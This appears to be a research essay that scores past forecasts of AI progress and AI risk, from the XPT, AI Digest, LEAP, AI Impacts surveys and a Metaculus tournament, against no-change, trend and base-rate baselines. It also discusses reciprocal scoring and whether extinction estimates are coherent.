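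Solving all of these problems would still leave Muehlhauser's objection about baselines. He suggests comparing old forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same period or with a simple extrapolation from past data, but such comparisons are rarely available. Fye et al. and Mullins compared the forecasts they studied with models of random guessing, but Muehlhauser found this unconvincing.

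For a few forecasts, a trend baseline is easy to reconstruct. A 1980 forecast in Mullins's collection was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Continuing the growth rate of the early 1970s, roughly 1.9% a year, gives about 6.6 billion. The forecast was closer than the trend, but it looked accurate mostly because population growth is steady.

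### When experts had an advantage

The nuclear forecasts are the only ones here in which specialists clearly beat both a baseline and well-informed outsiders over decades. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose commentary Tetlock and colleagues discuss, suggests that experts have an advantage when the causes of events are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists know how to look for them. Borders change for many reasons, and knowing about one secession may not help much in predicting the next.

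If this explanation is right, a short checklist might capture much of what the specialists knew. Tetlock and colleagues propose asking whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could stop it. Nobody has tested this checklist on new cases. If it predicted them well, evaluators could use it as a more demanding baseline, since specialists would need to know something beyond the four answers to beat it.

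AI questions vary in how closely they fit Treisman's description. Only a few companies and governments have enough chips, electricity and money to build the largest AI systems, so specialists may have an advantage on questions about who will build them and when, as they did with nuclear weapons. Questions about benchmark scores are more like those about energy costs. Both have past data, extrapolating the trend is a strong baseline, and progress has often been faster than experts expected. AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred after the XPT (24.6% on average, compared with 9.7%), but those questions are too closely related to show which group knows more.

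The nuclear result also compares specialists with generalists who had no special record of accuracy, so it doesn't show that specialists would beat superforecasters. Evidence comparing those two groups has its own problems. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that researchers on the Good Judgment Project chose after the fact how to combine forecasts, though they reported that several other methods were almost as accurate.

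Averaging several people's forecasts helps, whoever the forecasters are. In the nuclear and border forecasts, the average of enough people beat the typical individual and the hindsight base rate at every horizon, and averaging helped most at 25 years. A more complex method that tried to combine each person's separate information did best at 5 and 10 years, but a simple average was slightly better at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that at long range people disagree mostly because of random error, which averaging removes. Averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast technology will improve.

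Of the events in these studies, nuclear war is the most similar to an AI catastrophe. It has many possible causes and has not happened since 1945. In 1997, the same 34 people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Years ahead | Non-specialists | Nuclear specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 5% |
| 25 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 30% | 29% |
| 100 | 42% | 40% |

No such attack occurred in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score, at about 0.01 compared with 0.06. But a single nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed the order, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the non-specialists 0.73. People who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities, with correlations of 0.55 at 10 years and 0.77 at 100 years.

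Tetlock and colleagues had hoped that accuracy on the earlier questions would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It couldn't do so for nuclear war, because the two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years. The XPT's experts and superforecasters do disagree about 2100, so their accuracy on nearer questions could in principle be a reason to prefer one group's estimate. But skill on one subject may not carry over to another, and the specialists' success with nuclear proliferation does not even show that they could forecast nuclear war.

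## How AI forecasts have done against simple baselines

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known outcomes. On these, the typical participant beat educated members of the public by 1.82 standard deviations, the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. But individual participants failed to beat a no-change forecast or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

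The participants expected too little change in AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the outcomes that occurred, along with the experts' information gain over the superforecasters.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
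| Date of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 1.5 bits |

The simple rules could still win overall because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept following slow trends.

The two findings are compatible because a superforecaster can beat the no-change forecast on the AI questions and still lose to it across the whole tournament. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 38 questions were yes-or-no and that changes happened only on the four AI questions. The no-change forecast would have a total Brier score of 4. A superforecaster who gave each AI change a 9.7% chance would score 3.26 on those four questions, which is 0.74 better. But giving a 15% chance to each of the other 34 changes would add 0.77, so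 the superforecaster would lose overall.

The institute's summary compares participants with the two rules on all 38 questions together, so it doesn't show how the trend rule did on AI alone. At least one XPT forecast was far below the trend. According to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on the largest AI training runs to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, while the research group Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over ten years, spending would grow about 2.8-fold at 11% a year and about 19-fold at 34%.

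The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI may come partly from a general expectation that technology will advance quickly. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on green technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the experts' median forecast was a cost of $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million, so a forecast of zero would have been closer than either.

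### One year of AI forecasts, rescored

In late 2024 and early 2025, AI Digest, a website and newsletter about AI, asked 421 people to forecast several measures of AI progress at the end of 2025. The results, which Epoch AI published, provide a separate test on AI questions. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they seemed more likely than most to overestimate AI progress.

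Five of the questions were about benchmarks: RE-Bench for machine-learning research (where a score of 1 is the level of human experts), SWE-bench Verified for software repairs, Cybench for cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld for everyday computer tasks and FrontierMath for difficult mathematics. The others in the table were about the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

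The survey's published results include the starting values, so we can score the median forecasts against a baseline that assumes no change. We use absolute error for the skill scores because forecasters minimise their expected absolute error by reporting their median.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | No-change error | Forecast error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 94% |
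| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 7.1 | 73% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 0.7 | 98% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 25.7 | 14.4 | 44% |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.175 | 1.375 | −686% |

The forecasters easily beat the no-change forecast on everything except public concern, where their error was nearly eight times as large. This is the reverse of the XPT result, in large part because AI Digest asked mainly about things that were changing fast, where a no-change forecast is a weak baseline.

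Some of these skill scores are too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score to about 24%. If the no-change forecast starts from the new SWE-bench score, the forecasters' skill on that benchmark falls from 73% to 23%. On the log-odds scale, the no-change forecast was slightly closer to the outcome than the forecasters' predictions were.

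The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% too low among respondents who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The median for the two groups combined was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%.

The starting value and the outcome should come from the same tester. The 24% starting value was OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the survey used Epoch AI's measurements for the outcome, and Epoch's best figure for o3 was 18.7%. OSWorld has a related problem because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

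### How fast a trend would have had to be

A trend baseline needs a past rate of growth, which the survey's starting values don't provide. But we can work out which growth rates would have given more accurate predictions than the forecasters did. The table shows growth in the odds of a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Growth in odds that forecasters expected | Actual growth | Growth rates that would have beaten them |
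|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.0 times | 3.5 times | 2.0 to 6.0 times |
| Cybench | 3.0 times | 8.5 times | 3.0 to 24 times |
| OSWorld | 4.6 times | 8.2 times | 4.6 to 14 times |
| FrontierMath | 33 times | 34 times | 33 to 35 times |

A rule that multiplied the odds by five would have beaten the forecasters on the first three benchmarks, but it would have predicted only 9% on FrontierMath, and nobody had a particular reason to choose five in advance. If the rule had started from o3's SWE-bench score, it would have forecast 93% on SWE-bench and done worse than the forecasters.

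Many respondents based their revenue forecasts on growth of two to three times a year, which can serve as a trend baseline. Starting from $4.7 billion, that growth gives $9.4 billion to $14.1 billion, so the median forecast of $16 billion was more accurate than the trend. But the $4.7 billion included an August figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and the same growth rates then give $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion, a range that includes the median forecast.

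The forecasters were therefore more accurate than the slower trend from either starting value, but less accurate than the faster trend from the corrected value. Most of their error came from underestimating revenue growth. Revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year, and even the faster trend was $11.2 billion too low.

### Intervals and risk levels

A little over a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, the share of intervals that contained the true value ranged from 70% to 87% and averaged 81%. For revenue, it was only 58%. The benchmark figures are limited evidence of good calibration because they depend on only five outcomes. A slightly different Cybench score could have moved dozens of intervals from wrong to right at once.

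Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, while a forecast of no change scored 1, the worst possible. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

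These are the survey's closest questions to AI risk, but they measure OpenAI's judgments about its models, so respondents had to predict the company's behaviour as well as the models' abilities. Some expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's forecasts cover later dates, so most of them haven't resolved. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys of the panel's 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI reached 94% in September 2026.

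The experts also forecast slower progress than a simple trend would have. To go from Epoch's 18.7% for o3 to 75% at the end of 2030, the odds would have to multiply by about 1.5 each year. In 2025 they roughly tripled. Only part of that record existed when the experts answered, so a baseline that used all of it would be unfair. But even a cautious rule that doubled the odds every year would have forecast 94% for the end of 2030, a score AI reached more than four years before that date.

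The median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

This miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter under the report points out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 33% score is roughly 15% to 58%. The experts also beat the no-change forecast of 7%. The question is resolved by the highest score on any of the changing problem sets, so models get several chances at a lucky result and the final answer cannot fall below 33%.

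Forecasts of AI use at work may also have been wrong because the panel saw a starting value that was too low. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The panel had seen a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study, which means they expected the share to double. A later version estimated a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues chose the midpoint, 4.1%, as the new starting value. Measured from 4.1%, the share grew by only about 39%. If the midpoint is right, the forecasters overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the final share.

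Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Extending 2025's growth would also have underestimated their revenue, giving about $75 billion by the end of July, even starting from a 2025 year-end figure of $30.4 billion that includes xAI. Forecasts of AI's effect on the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there hasn't been one.

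### The researchers' surveys

In December 2024, the research project AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

The researchers' median looks especially poor next to a rule that uses no knowledge of the field. The Clay Mathematics Institute published the list of problems in 2000, and by December 2024, nearly 25 years later, AI had solved none of them. Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule gives an even chance that the wait will last as long again, which puts the rule's median at about 2049. The researchers' median was five years further from the truth. Counting from the Dartmouth conference in 1956 instead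 moves the rule's median to about 2093, so whether the researchers did worse than the rule depends on the starting date.

LEAP's experts did better. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Applied from mid-2025, the same rule gives 38% if the count starts in 2000 and 18% if it starts in 1956. The median forecast therefore beat both versions, though the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving less than 30% and a quarter more than 81%. But a forecast for 2040 scores the same whether the event happens in 2026 or 2039. With a constant yearly chance, 60% by 2040 implies only about a 7% chance by September 2026.

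The earlier AI Impacts surveys asked about 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay, folding laundry and beating the best Angry Birds players. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the predictions after the release of ChatGPT. The 2016 survey looked excellent. By Alexander's count, AI reached six milestones before the researchers' median date and missed the date for six others. The researchers' median for a school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

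The forecasts in the 2022 survey, which asked the same questions, looked very inaccurate. AI had reached nine milestones, all before the median date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. Some had happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the researchers' median for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT achieved five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

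Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever year they are asked. The answers fit this idea fairly well. Half of the 32 milestones in the 2022 survey had a median of 2027, five years away. The typical median was three years later in the second survey than in the first, which was held six years earlier. It would have moved by six years if the researchers had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates.

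A useful baseline for such a survey therefore predicts the same waiting time for every milestone. The researchers would beat it only if they could tell which milestones would come first. Alexander found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order of the milestones, so their forecasts added very little information to this baseline. Angry Birds had the earliest predicted date in 2022, but AI still hadn't beaten the best players when Alexander wrote.

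### An earlier tournament on Metaculus

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress, with prize money for accurate forecasters. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the crowd's forecasts on the 69 questions with clear outcomes by June 2023. Most of these outcomes came before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the scores mostly reflect forecasts made before AI became a major public subject.

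On the AI questions, the crowd narrowly beat chance, defined as a flat distribution over the range of possible answers. About 70% of its forecasts beat this baseline. Its average log score relative to it was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them. The question writers may also have chosen narrower ranges, which make a flat distribution harder to beat.

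Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress, but this average combined errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Some of the overestimates probably had little to do with AI. For example, several questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

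Alexander also reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's yes-or-no forecasts with Laplace's rule. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points over 1,373 questions on all subjects and by 0.88 over the 56 about AI. So the crowd knew something about AI beyond a simple count of past events, though its advantage was about 30% smaller than across all subjects. Neither analysis compared the crowd with a trend.

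### Does a record of underestimates mean faster progress?

The record, including results like LEAP's, supports a weaker conclusion than that everyone underestimates AI and we should expect faster progress than any current forecast. This is partly because forecasts that predicted too little progress tend to get scored first.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 milestones an even chance of happening within five years, with the same chance every year. About 13 will happen in the first year, all before the forecaster's median date, and none of the others can be late until five years have passed. Someone who checks after one year will therefore find about 13 underestimates of the pace of progress and no overestimates, even though the forecasts are calibrated.

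The earliest median date for any milestone in the 2022 survey of AI researchers was 2024. None of the median dates had passed when Alexander graded the survey, so every milestone that AI had reached had to count as early, and none could count as late. The 2016 survey looked more balanced partly because some of its dates had already passed.

The direction of these errors is therefore weak evidence, but their number still matters. If the panel were calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have happened before the dates by which it gave them a 10% chance, but eight did. However, three of the nine milestones had happened before the survey, and five came from ChatGPT. The researchers clearly knew too little about the current state of AI, but the eight early milestones should count as far fewer than eight independent surprises.

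The Olympiad question, one of the XPT's four AI questions with known outcomes, has the same problem. It was about when AI would win a gold medal, and it resolved in 2025 only because AI won one. The other three questions were about benchmark scores by a set date. Excluding the Olympiad question raises the average probability that superforecasters gave to what happened from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average from 24.6% to 30%. These averages are still low, so the participants underestimated benchmark progress.

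Until 2030, LEAP's results will mostly reveal forecasts that were too low. AI has already passed the experts' median forecast for FrontierMath, so that forecast was too low. Cotra likewise judged her forecast of AI time horizons too slow ten months before its date. LEAP's experts also expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and 15% of adults to use AI for companionship every day. If those forecasts are too high, nobody can mark them wrong for another four years.

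Writers also choose which forecasts to revisit. Todd's list is useful because it includes some predictions that held up, but it isn't a random sample. A list chosen differently can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest public predictions about AI". It had settled five by September and counted only one as correct, the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal. The other four all overestimated the pace of change. They included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

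Forecasts with fixed dates avoid the early-resolution problem, provided that the evaluator scores all of them. Three sets now allow a comparison.

| Forecasts | AI benchmarks | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, scored in 2023 | Too low | Computing power and research papers too high |
| XPT, scored in 2025 | Too low on all three | Green technology too high |
| AI Digest, scored at the end of 2025 | Too low on four of five, but only slightly on two | Revenue much too low, public concern too high |

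Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in all three sets, which is good evidence of a bias. Their errors outside benchmarks follow no consistent pattern, though they clearly underestimated AI revenue. That underestimate matters because revenue suggests that people find the systems useful as well as impressive on tests.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, also made dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable predictions for 2025 came true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The scenario's forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, so even in the past two years, not everyone underestimated AI. But they were much closer than the researchers who expected a famous mathematical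 problem to remain unsolved until 2054.

An evaluator could try to correct the bias by raising every new forecast. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages were too low by an average of 0.27 on the log-odds scale. Correcting for this would multiply the odds by 1.3, raising a forecast of 60% to 66%. But the standard error of that average is 0.34, which is larger than the correction, so the survey is consistent with no correction or a much larger one.

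Forecasters also learn from their mistakes, so a correction based on old errors may come too late. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two errors that made his forecasts too slow, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. The AI Digest respondents who had seen o3's results overestimated scores on FrontierMath, so raising their forecasts would have made them less accurate.

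Forecasts of AI progress could be too low every year even if progress were not accelerating. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every year, and a forecaster always predicts that it will grow by 50%. The forecast will be too low every year, although the growth rate never changes. Predicting continued doubling would correct the error, but predicting anything faster would require evidence that the growth rate is rising.

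METR recently estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this estimate persuaded them to move their own forecasts earlier. They now think AI will probably become able to replace all of a leading company's human AI researchers in 2027. In August, the most bullish of them gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, but it measures the speed of progress directly, unlike a list of forecasts that AI progress has beaten.

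## Estimates whose outcome cannot be observed yet

Waiting will do little to settle the disagreement about extinction. The XPT medians for extinction by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. If each implies a constant yearly risk from 2022, each year that humanity survives favours the lower estimate only slightly. The table gives the superforecasters' information gain over the experts.

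| Humanity survives to | Gain at constant yearly risk | Gain using each group's median for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.004 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 2050 | 0.014 bits | 0.016 bits |
| 2100 | 0.04 bits | 0.04 bits |

The last column uses the medians Hadshar reports for each date. The 2030 medians were 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among experts, so survival until then is even less informative than it would be if the risk were constant.

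If someone starts out thinking the two estimates are equally likely to be right, then under the constant risks, survival until 2030 should raise their probability that the lower one is right to 50.07%, and survival until 2100 should raise it to 50.7%. It would take about 2,000 years of survival to make the lower estimate twice as credible as the higher one.

Extinction would be much stronger evidence, about three bits in the experts' favour, but nobody would be left to score it or to collect a prize for predicting it. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the XPT mostly rewarded other things, such as forecasts of smaller disasters that might precede extinction. Beyond that, the organisers had to trust people with good records to give their honest opinions.

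The question about an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is a little better, because people would survive to score it. The superforecasters' 2.13% would score 0.15 bits better than the experts' 12% if no such catastrophe occurs by 2100, and 2.5 bits worse if one does.

### Accuracy on short-range questions

One substitute for scoring these estimates directly is to trust whoever has been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tested whether this would favour higher or lower risk estimates. It compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved XPT questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

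This makes a strong relationship between skill and risk estimates unlikely. If all 169 participants were included, a measured correlation of zero would be consistent with a true correlation between about -0.15 and 0.15. But 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill. If lasting differences in skill account for 40% of the variation in accuracy scores, the correlation between skill and risk estimates could be as large as 0.24 in either direction. Even so, neither the worried nor the unworried participants had a clearly better short-range record.

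The institute compared forecasters' accuracy with the size of their risk estimates, and nobody knows how accurate those estimates are, so the result does not show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Suppose the true risk is 1%, skilled forecasters give estimates between 0.5% and 2%, and unskilled ones give estimates between 0.02% and 50%. The typical estimate could be 1% in both groups, and the correlation would then be about zero even though the skilled forecasters were much closer to the truth. An evaluator should therefore also check whether the most accurate participants agree with one another more than the least accurate do. If they disagreed just as widely, it would be hard to argue that their skill carried over to long-range questions, though agreement wouldn't prove them right.

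The correlation could also be near zero because worried and unworried people made similar short-range forecasts and so got similar scores, whatever they believed about 2100. According to a passage that a commenter quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. That may be right, but someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only in the 2040s would give the same pattern of forecasts.

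The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 may separate the two sides better than benchmark scores did, because more of them are about AI's effects on the economy. Until then, people can find anecdotes for either view. Another commenter under the announcement points out that several of the best performers in a 2023 forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but concedes that the sample is tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping communities.

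### Predicting what other forecasters will say

An evaluator can also score forecasts against other people's forecasts, which are available immediately. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records, dividing them into two teams that don't communicate, and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The reward falls as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows.

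The method relies on each forecaster expecting the others to try hard. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, another Astral Codex Ten post, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. But forecasters could settle on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once all three give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it alone.

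If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by working carefully too. That expectation is doubtful for AI extinction, since people who have studied it for years reach very different answers.

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to three groups. One group was scored on predicting other forecasters' forecasts, one on the actual outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and one on neither. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as scoring on real outcomes does. However, the test needed questions with known outcomes, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts of 2100.

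Reciprocal scoring can also give forecasters a reason to hide what they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few others understand will score better by ignoring it if the other team won't find it. To counter this, Karger and colleagues propose using large teams that share information freely. If the other team has 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But if each person's chance is 1%, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. Reciprocal scoring is therefore least suited to questions on which a few specialists know something that others don't, and such knowledge is the usual reason for consulting experts.

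In the XPT's version, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. The table compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| AI risk by 2100 | Superforecasters: all | Superforecasters: top fifth | Experts: all | Experts: top fifth |
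|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Among the top predictors, the gap between the groups' extinction estimates shrinks from a factor of eight to less than three. But the top fifths included only 5 experts and 16 superforecasters, so a few people could have changed these medians considerably.

The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for sharing the group's errors. If most forecasters are too complacent, someone equally complacent can use their own answer to predict everyone else's. In principle, a worried participant in the XPT could have scored well by recognising that the others were less worried. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, and the 2025 paper found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts.

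Whatever the true risk is, this tendency could produce some of the pattern in the table. Suppose the group's median is 0.38%, and everyone's guess of that median falls midway, on a logarithmic scale, between it and their own estimate. Someone who believes 5% guesses 1.4% and is wrong by 1.0 percentage point. Someone who believes 0.03% guesses 0.11% and is wrong by 0.27 points. Both people's estimates differ from the median by a factor of about 13, but if errors are squared in percentage points, the worried person's penalty is 13 times as large. An evaluator could reduce this bias by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale.

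Superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar raises another possibility, that superforecasters know each other's opinions because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts.

Hadshar also cites evidence that people with good reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate on short-range questions. This is compatible with the XPT's finding that short-range accuracy was unrelated to risk estimates. If reciprocal scores had a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy and −0.3 with risk estimates, and nothing else connected accuracy to risk estimates, those two would have a correlation of only −0.09, which the XPT was too small to detect. But a link this weak would be a poor reason to prefer the lower estimates.

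In the tournament's 2022 design paper, Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard" and advise trusting them only when they have been shown to reduce noise, reduce bias or help predict real outcomes. An evaluator can add a baseline, such as assuming that everyone else shares the participant's opinion. Participants who predict others no better than this baseline have shown only that their own opinions are typical.

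### Whether the estimates are coherent

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome, because a forecaster's probabilities can contradict each other. For example, the risk of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the risk by 2050, and the total risk of extinction can't be lower than the risk from AI alone.

Suppose someone gives a 3% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance that it will kill at least a tenth of humanity by then. Extinction would kill more than a tenth of humanity, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. Replacing both with 2.5% gives a better total Brier score whatever happens.

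| Outcome | Total Brier score for 3% and 2% | Total Brier score for 2.5% and 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00130 | 0.00125 |
| Catastrophe without extinction | 0.9613 | 0.9513 |
| Extinction | 1.9013 | 1.9013 (lower by 0.00005) |

The XPT medians pass the simplest test because they rise with time in both groups. Converting them to yearly risks shows more about what each group expects.

| Period | Superforecasters' yearly risk of extinction from AI | Experts' yearly risk | Ratio |
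|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 | 200 |
| 2030–2050 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 36 |
| 2050–2100 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 5.5 |

The superforecasters' figures imply a risk that keeps rising, while the experts' figures imply one that peaks before 2050 and then falls somewhat. Both patterns are coherent, and the experts' pattern would make sense if they think humanity will either lose control of AI by mid-century or learn to manage it. The groups also disagree much more about the next few decades than about the end of the century.

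The superforecasters' totals are less consistent with their estimates for individual causes. Their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to only 0.47%. For 2050, the total was 0.3%, about seven times the sum for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens. The tournament has no separate figure for pathogens by 2050, but they added only 0.012 percentage points to the 2100 sum.

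The superforecasters may have been allowing for causes that the tournament didn't list. The medians for separate causes also don't have to add up to the median total, even if every participant is coherent. If three people each give a 1% risk to a different cause and 0% to the other two, the median for every cause is 0%, but everyone's total is 1%. An evaluator should therefore test coherence on individuals' answers and treat group medians only as a hint of incoherence.

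A survey after the tournament allows another check. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered it, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose to 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because otherwise that scenario alone would put the risk above 0.225%. The experts' medians were 2% and 6%, which limit that chance to 33%. But the question that assumed AGI by 2070 asked about human extinction without specifying that AI caused it, so these limits don't apply if some respondents included other causes.

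Tetlock and colleagues also describe a well-replicated tendency to underestimate how fast risk accumulates over time. The non-specialists' nuclear war forecasts in their study, described earlier, fit this pattern. If the yearly risk is constant, the non-specialists' 13% over 10 years implies 29% over 25 years, 50% over 50 and 75% over 100, but they gave 18%, 30% and 42%. The nuclear specialists' 5% over 10 years implies 12%, 23% and 40%, and they gave 11%, 29% and 40%. The non-specialists' forecasts could still be coherent if they expected the yearly risk to fall, and an evaluator could ask them whether they did.

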